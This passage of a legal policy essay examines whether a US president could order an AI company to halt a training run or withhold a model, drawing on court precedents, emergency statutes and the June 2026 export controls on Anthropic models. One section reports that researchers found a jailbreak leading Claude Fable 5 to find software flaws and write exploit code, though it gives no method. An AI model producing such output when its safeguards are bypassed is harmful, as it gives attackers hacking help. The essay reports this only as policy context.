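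The case supports order A less than it first appears to. Rehnquist used the mildness of the order in that case to support a conclusion he had already reached from statutes and history, and he stressed that the ruling was narrow. The practice he relied on went back to 1799, and Congress had created a procedure for distributing the money from settlements. The claims were against a foreign government, and the settlement was part of a bargain to free hostages. A training run in Texas has no comparable connection with diplomacy, although a treaty to pause AI development worldwide would create one.

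The Court showed how much that history mattered in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because American police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. In a February 2005 memorandum, President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, who was on death row. Bush's lawyers cited the claims settlements that the Court had accepted in 1981. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the government had not found any earlier president who had given state courts such a directive.

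Bush's memorandum took no property, yet Roberts began his analysis with Black's 1952 statement that presidential power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. He put the memorandum in Jackson's third category because the treaties left it to Congress to turn the international ruling into domestic law. Roberts called the president's reasons "plainly compelling" and still ruled against him. Medellín's case concerned state courts, which have their own constitutional protection from federal commands, so it doesn't settle what a president may order a company to do. But the ruling makes it very hard to argue that the 1952 test applies only to seizures.

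Together, the three rulings suggest that acquiescence requires a past practice that Congress knew about and that resembles what the president has now done. Related statutes that also suggest congressional acceptance help a great deal. A halt to AI training has almost none of this support, since there is not yet a practice in which Congress could acquiesce. The nearest thing to a precedent is the brief block on two finished Anthropic models in June 2026, which was a single episode involving export control law.

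That could change if presidents ordered several halts over the next decade and Congress, knowing of them, kept passing AI laws that left the power alone. A later court could treat that pattern as Congress's consent. A company that goes along with the first halt order to avoid a conflict would help create the precedent for the next one, so it has good reason to put its objection on record.

### Potatoes and gasoline

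Lower courts have also heard cases about presidents' attempts to regulate ordinary business. The earliest after the steel case involved a shipload of potatoes. In 1948 the federal government was buying surplus American potatoes to support their price, and it did not want cheap Canadian potatoes to push the price back down. Without going to Congress, the State Department made an agreement under which Canada would let exporters send seed potatoes to the United States only if the buyer promised in the contract not to divert them for use as food.

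Guy W. Capps, Inc., a company in Norfolk, Virginia, bought 48,544 hundred-pound sacks on those terms and sold them to a subsidiary of the A&P grocery chain. The government sued for damages and lost in the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, ten months after the steel decision. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), Judge Parker thought the company had probably broken its promise and cost the government money, but he still found the agreement void and the promise unenforceable.

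Parker's first reason was that the import ban did not comply with a 1948 statute, which let the president limit farm imports only after a Tariff Commission investigation, and never to less than half their usual volume. The State Department had shut out eating potatoes entirely by exchanging letters with an ambassador. Parker's second reason was that the president had no inherent power to impose the ban. Regulating interstate and foreign commerce, he wrote, is "not among the powers incident to the Presidential office". He quoted Black's lawmaking passage and Jackson's third category, and applied both to a trade rule without asking whether it involved a seizure.

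This is the clearest early support for the broad reading, but Parker weakened it by then resting on narrower ground. He concluded that whatever a president might do about foreign trade when Congress has not acted, he could not bypass a procedure that Congress had prescribed. The government appealed, and in 1955 the Supreme Court affirmed in *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.*, with Burton writing, only because the government had failed to prove the alleged breach of contract. The Court therefore neither endorsed nor disapproved the Fourth Circuit's view of presidential power.

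Parker also held that the government could not sue for damages over what was really a breach of a trade regulation unless Congress had expressly authorised the suit. If other courts agree, the government could not recover damages from a company that continued a training run after a president ordered it halted on his own authority.

Carter's gasoline fee had a more impressive justification than the potato measure. On 2 April 1980, with the hostages still in Tehran, he imposed a fee of ten cents a gallon. In *Proclamation 4744*, Carter (1980) cited a formal finding that oil imports threatened national security and called gasoline consumption the largest single cause of American dependence on foreign oil. He relied mainly on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust" imports that endanger national security.

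The Supreme Court had already read that section broadly in 1976, when it upheld President Gerald Ford's fee on imported oil but warned that the section might not cover actions with only a remote effect on imports. Carter's fee applied to all gasoline, including gasoline refined from American crude. On 13 May 1980, two days before the fee was due to start, Judge Aubrey Robinson blocked it in *Independent Gasoline Marketers Council v. Duncan*. According to The Michigan Daily's *Judge strikes down Carter's dime-a-gallon gasoline hike* (1980), Robinson said that a fee on only imported gasoline and foreign crude would have been lawful.

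The Justice Department's *The President's Power to Impose a Fee on Imported Oil* (1982) quotes the judge's reasons for ruling against the programme. It would reduce imports only slightly, it would do so by controlling domestic goods, and Congress had so far refused to let the president cut gasoline use with a fee. According to the memorandum, the Department's lawyers had doubted in January 1980 whether section 232 allowed such a programme, but still approved the final proclamation. After the ruling, Congress abolished the programme over Carter's veto.

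The Christian Science Monitor's *Carter-oil import fee blocked by federal judge* (1980) reported that Robinson cited the steel case as a precedent. A gas station owner who must charge an extra ten cents still owns the station, but Robinson evidently thought the steel case was still relevant. His ruling is also useful to an AI company because a president might present a halt to domestic training as a trade or export measure, since those statutes grant broad powers. *Duncan* is a warning that judges will ask where the order's main effect falls.

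### Conditions on government contracts

Presidents can also influence companies by ordering the government not to buy from those that don't comply with their demands. These orders are milder than order A, since a company that ignores them loses only its government business. If mildness counted for much in the constitutional analysis, court rulings on these orders should reflect it.

In November 1978, President Carter used federal contracts to fight inflation. His order set voluntary standards, including a limit of seven per cent a year on wage rises, and required large federal contractors to certify that they were complying. A company that broke the standards could lose contracts worth more than $5 million. The programme covered about $50 billion of federal purchases. Labour unions sued, and a district judge blocked the programme, but the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,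 reversed his decision six to three.

Wright (1979), in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn*, began by rejecting the unions' comparison with the steel seizure. He distinguished the two cases by the source of the power each president claimed, not by the fact that Truman seized the mills and Carter seized nothing. Truman invoked inherent power, while Carter relied entirely on a 1949 procurement statute that let the president set policies for "economical and efficient" purchasing. Wright found a close enough connection between lower inflation and cheaper purchasing, but warned that he was not giving the president a "blank check".

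The order's mildness did matter at a later step. The law that set up Carter's wage and price council included a statement that it did not authorise any "mandatory economic controls". Wright held that the contract programme was not mandatory, because it lacked "coercion and enforceable legal duty" and nobody has a right to a government contract. He contrasted it with the wage and price controls of the Second World War, Korea and the early 1970s, which carried legal penalties. A president's lawyers can fairly cite this as a case where mildness helped, but it helped because nobody had a legal duty to obey, and order A would impose such a duty.

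President Bill Clinton relied on the same procurement statute in March 1995, when he barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced workers on a lawful strike. A bill to outlaw that practice had recently failed in the Senate. The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and several other groups and companies sued. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Reich* (1995), the D.C. Circuit let the suit go ahead before the government had punished anyone. The court accepted that the order's existence alone could harm employers, because it discouraged them from using a lawful bargaining tactic.

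The following year, Silberman (1996) struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich*, holding that it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. Federal contractors and their subcontractors employed about 26 million people, 22 per cent of the workforce, so the government's choice of whom to buy from had become a way to change labour law.

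In 2003 the D.C. Circuit ruled on an order by George W. Bush that required contractors to post notices about workers' rights to withhold some union fees. Government lawyers suggested that judges should check less strictly for conflict with labour law, since the order only set a condition in contracts and firms could do business elsewhere. The court answered that, at least in labour law, the ordinary rules apply whenever the government uses its purchasing to regulate. The order survived because it did not conflict with the labour statute.

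The contractor vaccine mandate was the largest recent test. In September 2021 President Joe Biden, who also cited the 1949 statute, ordered federal contractors to follow Covid-19 safety rules, which soon included vaccination for most of their workers. Between August 2022 and January 2023 three federal appeals courts, the Eleventh, Fifth and Sixth Circuits, ruled against the mandate. They held in substance that a law about efficient purchasing does not let the president set health rules for contractors' employees. Some of the judges relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it grants power of vast economic or political importance. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023. Biden withdrew it the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its own ruling because there was nothing left to decide.

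All of these courts debated what the procurement statute meant. The three courts did not read it more broadly even in response to a disease that had killed more than 600,000 Americans, and they ruled against the mandate even though it took the form of a contract term. The government's lawyers did not defend the mandate as an exercise of inherent power, which suggests they thought that argument was unlikely to succeed.

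### The record in one table

None of these presidents took over a private business. The table shows what each order did, where its legal support came from and what happened to it.

| Order | What it did | Statute behind it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodyguard for Justice Field, 1889 | Assigned a federal officer | Partly, as a fallback | Upheld |
| Suit against the Pullman strike, 1894 | Asked a judge to restrain union leaders | None clearly | Upheld |
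| Oil land withdrawal, 1909 | Closed government land to new claims | No, but long practice | Upheld |
| Cable landing ban, 1920 | Stopped a company's project | No | Blocked, rulings later set aside |
| Bank holiday, 1933 | Closed every bank | Doubtful, then ratified | No Supreme Court ruling before ratification |
| Potato agreement, 1948 | Restricted imports through contracts | No, conflict with statute | Void, affirmed on other grounds |
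| Wage and price standards, 1978 | Set a condition for contracts | Yes | Upheld |
| Gasoline fee, 1980 | Charged for all gasoline | Not one that reached so far | Blocked |
| Suspension of claims against Iran, 1981 | Stopped private lawsuits | Indirectly, with long practice | Upheld |
| Striker replacement rule, 1995 | Set a condition for contracts | Conflict with another statute | Struck down |
| Memorandum to state courts, 2005 | Commanded state judges | No | Not binding |
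| Contractor vaccine mandate, 2021 | Set a condition for contracts | Courts disagreed | Mostly blocked, then withdrawn |

No court in these cases upheld a binding domestic command to a private company on inherent power alone. In *Debs*, the closest case on inherent power, a judge gave the command. The suspension of claims came closest to binding a company, but Rehnquist found support for it in statutes and in nearly two centuries of practice.

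No court in the table held that a president needs less authority because his order leaves the owner in possession. Wright and Rehnquist counted an order's mildness in the president's favour, but only when interpreting what Congress had done. The government asked for gentler review on that ground in 2003, and the court refused. These cases weigh against the narrow reading of the steel case, at least the version that makes possession the deciding factor.

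### What the president can still argue

The president's lawyers can fairly reply that hardly any of the losing orders resembled an order halting AI training. The potato agreement ignored a procedure Congress had written for that problem. Clinton's order took away an option labour law gave employers, and Carter's fee did something Congress had declined to allow. These orders would have failed under Clark's approach in 1952 as well as Black's. A halt to AI training does not conflict with any comparable statute, unless the company can identify one.

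They could add that the emergencies were weak. Selling Canadian seed potatoes as food endangered no one's life, and hiring permanent replacements for strikers had been legal for decades. Judges who see no urgent danger have little reason to stretch the president's powers. This argument fits most of the cases, but it fits the vaccine mandate poorly, and in 1980 Carter had a formal national security finding and a hostage crisis. A president who faces an obvious emergency also has less need to act alone, because he can usually get help from Congress, as Roosevelt did in three days.

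The reply's strongest point is that the law in the middle category is still unsettled. Parker put aside the question of what a president could do about foreign trade if Congress had not acted, and Lamar's opinion left the original question about land unanswered. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a short, binding halt to a private activity in a real emergency where Congress had said nothing. A judge who upheld order A would have to decide a new question but would not have to overrule any precedent.

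The unanswered question helps the president less than it might seem to, because in a lawsuit he needs a reason why the company must obey. He would have to base that reason on *Neagle* and *Debs*, and the order most likely to be upheld would look rather different from order A. It would name a specific and imminent danger to federal systems or personnel, and it would expire within days unless Congress voted to extend it. The president would also ask a judge to enforce it immediately.

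## Looking for a statute that allows a halt to training

A president who wants to stop a training run would much rather cite an act of Congress than inherent power. A statute that fits would put the order in Jackson's first category, where the president's authority is strongest, and would probably supply the penalties he can't create himself. Congress has never passed a law about halting AI training, so government lawyers would have to make an older law fit order A, the 90-day halt to one named run. They would probably start with the Defense Production Act, because it covers ordinary domestic companies and two administrations have already turned to it with AI developers.

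### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to steer industry toward military production. Its main power of compulsion, in Title I, is now section 4511 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It lets the president do two things when he considers them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He may put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work, and to that end "require acceptance and performance" of them by anyone capable of doing the job. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary.

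The power over contracts lets the president make companies do things, but it doesn't obviously let the president stop them. The allocation power is more promising. It covers facilities, which the Act defines to include all types of buildings, so a data centre clearly qualifies. The argument would be about whether "allocate" can mean "leave idle". In ordinary English, to allocate something is to assign it to a person or a purpose, and leaving it idle does neither.

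The government has a better argument from history than from the dictionary. During the Korean War, officials used the power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers, and in October 1950 they banned new construction of places of amusement, such as bowling alleys and racetracks. The government had already closed gold mines in 1942 under a similar wartime power. The Commerce Department's current regulations support the government's case even more. They describe a type of allocation order, called a directive, that can require a company to stop producing an item or using particular facilities, and that description, read in isolation, fits order A.

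But all of those halts were meant to free something for another use. Officials stopped the construction of bowling alleys because they wanted the building materials for defence. Order A would stop the training run because of what it might produce, not because the government wants the chips. Commerce's regulations also define allocation as control over distribution, which suggests a directive is meant to distribute scarce things. And the regulations can't settle what Congress meant, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

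The Energy Department's version, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.217.50 Policy*, requires officials to spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers. This fits the idea that allocation means sharing a burden, whereas order A puts the whole burden on one company, though the rule doesn't govern AI chips.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Act also requires the president to find that the material in question is "scarce and critical" and that the country can't otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. The wording concerns control of a material's general distribution, so this condition may not apply to an order about a single training run. If it does, advanced chips might well qualify as scarce and critical, but their scarcity would be an odd reason to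 leave thousands of them switched off.

The government could try to avoid these problems by placing a defence order for 90 days of the company's entire computing capacity, which would stop the run by occupying its chips. This relies on the contract power, which is much better established, but the government would have to pay for the computing, and the company might move the run to rented chips elsewhere. A judge might also find that the order was a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official reason for adding it was contrived. The order would be much safer legally if the government really needed the chips, for example to test the company's finished models for dangerous abilities.

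If a court accepted any of these arguments, the government could prosecute anyone who wilfully disobeyed a Title I order to pause training, or ask a judge for an injunction. The Act also protects companies from liability to their customers for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Other parts of the Act would help only a little. In October 2023 President Biden used the information-gathering power in Title VII to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Trump later rescinded that order. Officials could use such reports to identify a worrying training run, but the information-gathering power would not let them stop it.

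The original Act also had a title that let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers had dismissed its procedure as too slow. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with those on wages, prices and labour disputes. A president therefore has less power to take property under the Act now than Truman had when he chose not to use it. The company's lawyers would argue that judges shouldn't read the surviving titles broadly to make up for the expired ones. The government could fairly reply that Congress has kept renewing the provision that contains the word "allocate".

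### The threat against Anthropic

The most aggressive known attempt to use Title I on an AI company came in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by Friday, or the government might use the Act to force the company to comply.

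In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers two demands the government might make. The first is for the same model without the contractual limits. He thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here, though Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its product. The second is for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions. This would be much harder to justify, because nothing in the Act clearly obliges a company to make a product it doesn't already sell, and the regulations by default let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who wrote that a power to compel new products "ought to be clearly stated in the law".

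No court had to decide the question, because Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday and turned to designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

In both demands, the government wanted more AI on its own terms, whereas order A demands less. A lawyer who thinks Title I can force a company to build something new would still have to explain how a law for obtaining goods can forbid making them. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected at the time that Congress had passed the Act to "mobilize the country's economic and industrial resources", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A senator's statement in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1950, but she describes the Act's purpose accurately, and that purpose is hard to reconcile with a halt.

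A halt is easier to defend under the First Amendment than the retraining demand. Rozenshtein thought forced retraining might violate the amendment by making Anthropic express values it rejects. Order A doesn't require the company to express anything, although the company might still argue that training a model is protected speech.

### Six days left

The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but only until 11 December. It was due to expire on 30 September, but section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it. The president signed that law on 2 September. The Senate had passed it by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A 90-day halt issued under Title I today would run about 12 weeks past the Act's expiry unless Congress renewed the Act.

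It is unclear what would happen to such an order after a lapse. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse but may carry out existing ones. That exception protects contracts and other obligations made before the lapse, but a bare command to stop work is not a contract, and it is not clearly an obligation of the same type. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the section protecting companies that comply from lawsuits is one of the few that never expire.

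Congress will probably renew the Act, but it may change the terms, and it has let the Act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act by five years and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also limits control of the civilian distribution of any material to one year, which the president could extend by up to 180 days. Neither limit would hinder order A much, because the president can declare a national emergency himself and the order lasts only 90 days.

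### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which Carter used to freeze Iranian assets, has wording that fits order A better. Once the president has declared an emergency, he may "prevent or prohibit" the "use" of certain property. Forbidding a company to use its chips for a training run is very close to what those words describe. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison.

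The Act covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so government lawyers would look for a foreign investor in the company, a foreign bank that had lent money against the chips or a foreign owner of the data centre. They could cite terrorism cases in which courts read "any interest" broadly and let the government freeze the assets of American charities. But a shareholder doesn't normally own a company's equipment. If one foreign shareholder were enough, the president could use the Act against almost any large listed company in the United States.

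The threat must also come wholly or substantially from abroad. A dangerous model that Americans are training in Texas is mainly a domestic threat. The government could argue that foreign spies might steal the weights. That risk is real, but better security would be a more obvious response than a halt.

The history of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act further weakens the president's case. Roosevelt had relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act for the bank holiday. In 1977 Congress limited that law to wartime again and wrote the new Act for peacetime, with a foreign-interest requirement. A president who used the new Act to stop a purely domestic training run would be claiming a power that Congress had deliberately removed.

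The Supreme Court interpreted the Act in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. Trump had used the Act to put tariffs on imports from most of the world, relying on the power it gives the president to "regulate" importation. The Court ruled against him six to three, and all six justices in the majority agreed that the ordinary meaning of the Act's verbs doesn't include a power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

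Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress and which some judges had used against the vaccine mandate. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him on that point. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Rozenshtein attributes the result to the doctrine, but the reasoning a majority joined was narrower.

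The tariff ruling could therefore help an AI company less than the company might hope. The tariffs failed because none of the statute's verbs covered them, but one of the verbs does cover a halt. The government instead lacks the foreign property the statute requires, and the tariff case wasn't decided on that question. The ruling does undermine one argument for the president. The dissenters pointed out that he may ban a country's goods altogether, which is harsher than taxing them. The majority considered taxing a different kind of power from banning, not a lesser form of it. The government would have the same trouble arguing that a power to take a plant must include a power to stop its work.

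### Closing stations and taking plants

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president, upon proclaiming a state or threat of war, to "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communication", or to let a government department use or control it, with compensation to the owner. The president can do the same with radio stations in other national emergencies.

The government would have to argue that a data centre is a facility for wire communication. The signals that travel by cable between its chips are part of a calculation and don't convey anyone's messages. If internal cables were enough, every modern office would qualify. The president would have a stronger case for closing the network lines that lead into the building. This would cut off the company's customers but might not stop the training run, since the chips could keep processing data already stored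 inside. He would also need at least a threat of war, and a fear about one company's software doesn't meet that requirement.

The other candidate is section 3816 of Title 50, which now contains the Selective Service Act power that Clark said Truman could have used. The president may order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. Refusing such an order is a crime, and if the company refuses or fails to deliver, the president may take immediate possession of the plant and operate it to produce what the government needs, paying fair compensation.

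A model might not count as an "article", and rented computing time looks more like a service. But suppose a court allowed the government to order a military model, the company refused, and officials took over the data centre. They would control its chips, and training the military model could delay the company's own training run for months. They still couldn't shut the data centre down, because they may take it only to operate it.

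### Why possession has better statutory support than a halt

These statutes let the president take over a facility in a few narrow cases, but none plainly lets him order its owner to pause a training run, even though a pause is less drastic.

| Statute | Does it allow possession? | Does it allow order A? | Jackson's category if the government's reading fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Not since the requisition title expired | Only if "allocate" can mean "leave idle" | Probably the second |
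| Emergency economic powers | Only of a foreign attacker's property | Only with a foreign interest and a foreign threat | Probably the third |
| Section 706 | Yes, of communications facilities | Only if a data centre is one, and war threatens | Arguably the third |
| Section 3816 | Yes, of a plant that fails to fill a defence order | No | Probably the second for a halt, the third for a takeover without a refused order |

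The production statutes help the government get things made, mostly because Congress wrote them for wars in which factories made too little. It had little reason to imagine a product that was dangerous before it was finished. When Congress did want a president to be able to stop an activity, it said so plainly. Section 706 uses the word "closing", and a section of the 1933 banking law that is still in force forbids member banks to do business during an emergency except as the government permits. The company's lawyers would cite both as examples of how Congress writes a power to halt.

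The gap also gives presidents a bad incentive. A president who wants firm statutory support might do better to provoke a refusal and take over the plant under section 3816 than to ask for a 90-day pause, even though the takeover would intrude far more on the company.

Citing a statute can also hurt the president's case, as the last column of the table suggests. If he relies on the Defense Production Act and loses, the court has found only that Congress didn't give him this power, which probably leaves him in Jackson's middle category. If he relies on the emergency economic powers and loses because no foreigner has an interest in the chips, he has drawn the judge's attention to a limit that Congress set deliberately. Government lawyers might therefore leave out the statute whose verbs best describe a halt. They could plead several statutes together, as Rehnquist's use of related laws in 1981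 would encourage, but it would be hard to argue that four laws that each stop short of a halt together allow one.

### How clear the words must be

The major questions doctrine would make every one of these readings harder to defend, if a court applied it. Judges tend to look at the power the government's reading would create, as they did in 2021 when they ended a federal ban on evictions. That would weaken the government's argument that order A is too small to be major because it affects one run at one company for 90 days. The power here would plainly be major, because if the president may "allocate" a data centre by leaving it idle, he may presumably do the same to a newspaper's printing plant or a car factory whenever he thinks it would help national defence.

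The doctrine affects the four statutes differently. Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Production Act openly authorises some economic compulsion, so only the reach of that power is in doubt. The government's case weakens as a demand moves further from priority access to an existing product, and a halt for safety reasons is very different from such access. Congress was clear enough in granting the power to prohibit under the emergency economic powers and the power to close under section 706, but judges would want equal clarity before treating an American data centre as foreign property under the first or a telephone exchange under the second. The doctrine matters least for section 3816, which on any ordinary reading doesn't grant the power to order a halt.

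A president would describe the model as a military threat, partly because Justice Kavanaugh has argued that the major questions doctrine doesn't belong in national security and foreign affairs. He dissented in the tariff case with Justices Thomas and Alito. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett accepted no such exception. Kagan and the two justices who joined her would look for the best ordinary reading of the statute. The six justices who rejected the tariffs might therefore divide over a halt, particularly if the government relied on Commerce's regulations and the wartime construction ban. Order A would still probably lose under the Defense Production Act, but its chances are better than if all six had endorsed the doctrine.

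### Bills that Congress has not passed

Several proposals would deal with AI development directly, and each side could try to cite them as evidence of what Congress wants. One is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar. According to Reason magazine's November article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill's ban would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits of superintelligence.

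Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web described the draft that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Neither proposal is law, and courts are rightly wary of reading much into failed bills. The Supreme Court has called them a "particularly dangerous" basis for interpreting an earlier statute, because members vote against bills, or never take them up, for many reasons. A senator might have ignored the Sanders bill because it went too far, because it didn't go far enough or because an election was coming. The leaked draft is even weaker evidence, since a company wrote it, and both are much weaker evidence than the refusal of 1947.

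The bills could still hurt the president's case under the major questions doctrine. When the Supreme Court rejected Biden's cancellation of student debt in 2023, it took Congress's consideration of dozens of student loan bills as a sign of the issue's political importance. Lawyers for an AI company could make the same argument about the Sanders bill. They could add that its sponsors evidently thought a pause needed a new law, although sponsors often propose new laws to remove doubt about old ones.

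If Congress enacted something like Anthropic's draft, a president who blocked a model without going to court would be in roughly Truman's position when he bypassed the Taft-Hartley procedure. It is less certain that the statute would also rule out order A, because a power to block models might not cover unfinished ones. The company would cite *Little v. Barreme* and argue that by regulating one stage, Congress had barred the president from acting at the other. Drafters could avoid this dispute by specifying how the statute applies to training runs.

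### Emergency powers in ordinary use

A good argument against giving the president a clear power to halt training is that powers Congress grants for emergencies often end up in everyday use. The Defense Production Act is a current example. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October the administration used the Act to put $42 million toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million toward power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. A Republican congressman in a close race joined the pipeline announcement. Colin Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" and blames administrations of both parties.

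Those projects were subsidies that companies were free to refuse, but the administration justified them with the same phrase, "national defense", that triggers the compulsory powers in Title I. If a pipeline for household gas counts as national defense, a president could probably say the same of almost any AI model. He could then threaten to halt a company's training over an unrelated dispute, such as the terms of a military contract. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want just by having a power available. A company in the middle of a billion-dollar training run would be especially easy to pressure, because even a short halt would let its rivals catch up.

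The opposing argument starts with a real emergency in which the president has no clear power to act. He may do nothing while a dangerous run finishes, or he may stretch a statute about copper and aluminium to cover the case. If a frightened court lets him stretch it, the only limits on the resulting power will be those the judges think of at the time. Congress gave Roosevelt his banking law in three days, but everyone could see the queues outside the banks. Only a few engineers and officials might know of the evidence that a training run is dangerous, and some of it might be secret.

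A narrow power passed in advance seems safer than either of those outcomes. Taft-Hartley is a reasonable template because it requires an inquiry, involves a judge and sets a fixed limit of 80 days. A law on AI training could require the government to show a judge evidence of a specific danger before ordering a halt, or within days afterward if there was no time. Each halt could end automatically unless Congress extended it. The judge's role matters more than an expiry date on the law itself. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, which suggests that an emergency power can easily become permanent despite an expiry date.

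## Holding back a release: the orders and requests of June 2026

Export law gives a president a better starting point for holding back a finished model than for halting a training run. Releasing a model gives other people access to it, and Congress has long regulated who may receive sensitive American technology. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to block two finished models from Anthropic, and it limited the launch of a third, from OpenAI, simply by asking. These are the closest real cases to order B, which bars a company from releasing a finished model until officials approve.

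### From a voluntary scheme to a licence in ten days

The month began with an order that asked only for voluntary cooperation. Trump had planned to sign a version of it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly told Trump that people in the industry feared voluntary review could become licensing.

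Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

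The order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing applies only to section 3, which deals with the testing of new models. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department could use its power to license exports against an AI company without breaching the order. Section 5 also gives private parties no right to enforce the order against the government, so the company could not have relied on the disclaimer in court.

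On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

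Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. It adds that weaker models already on the market could do the same. Administration officials believed the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

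Officials made a request to Anthropic before they issued an order. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that in the first call, officials gave no details and wanted Fable offline within 90 minutes. The government's side says the company dismissed the warning, while the company's side denies that it ever refused to fix anything. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

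Bloomberg saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

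### The request to OpenAI and the return of the models

Both models were still offline on 25 June, when Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported a White House request to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government approved. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes.

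Lutnick partly relented towards Anthropic on the same day. He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. But he reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, and Fable stayed blocked.

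Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after further government tests.

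Three weeks of export controls had therefore led Anthropic to promise steps that the order of 2 June had left voluntary. The promises may well be good policy, and Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But Anthropic made them while the government was deciding whether the company could sell its best product.

### Was the letter lawful?

To defend the letter, Commerce would have to establish four things:

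- It may impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company.
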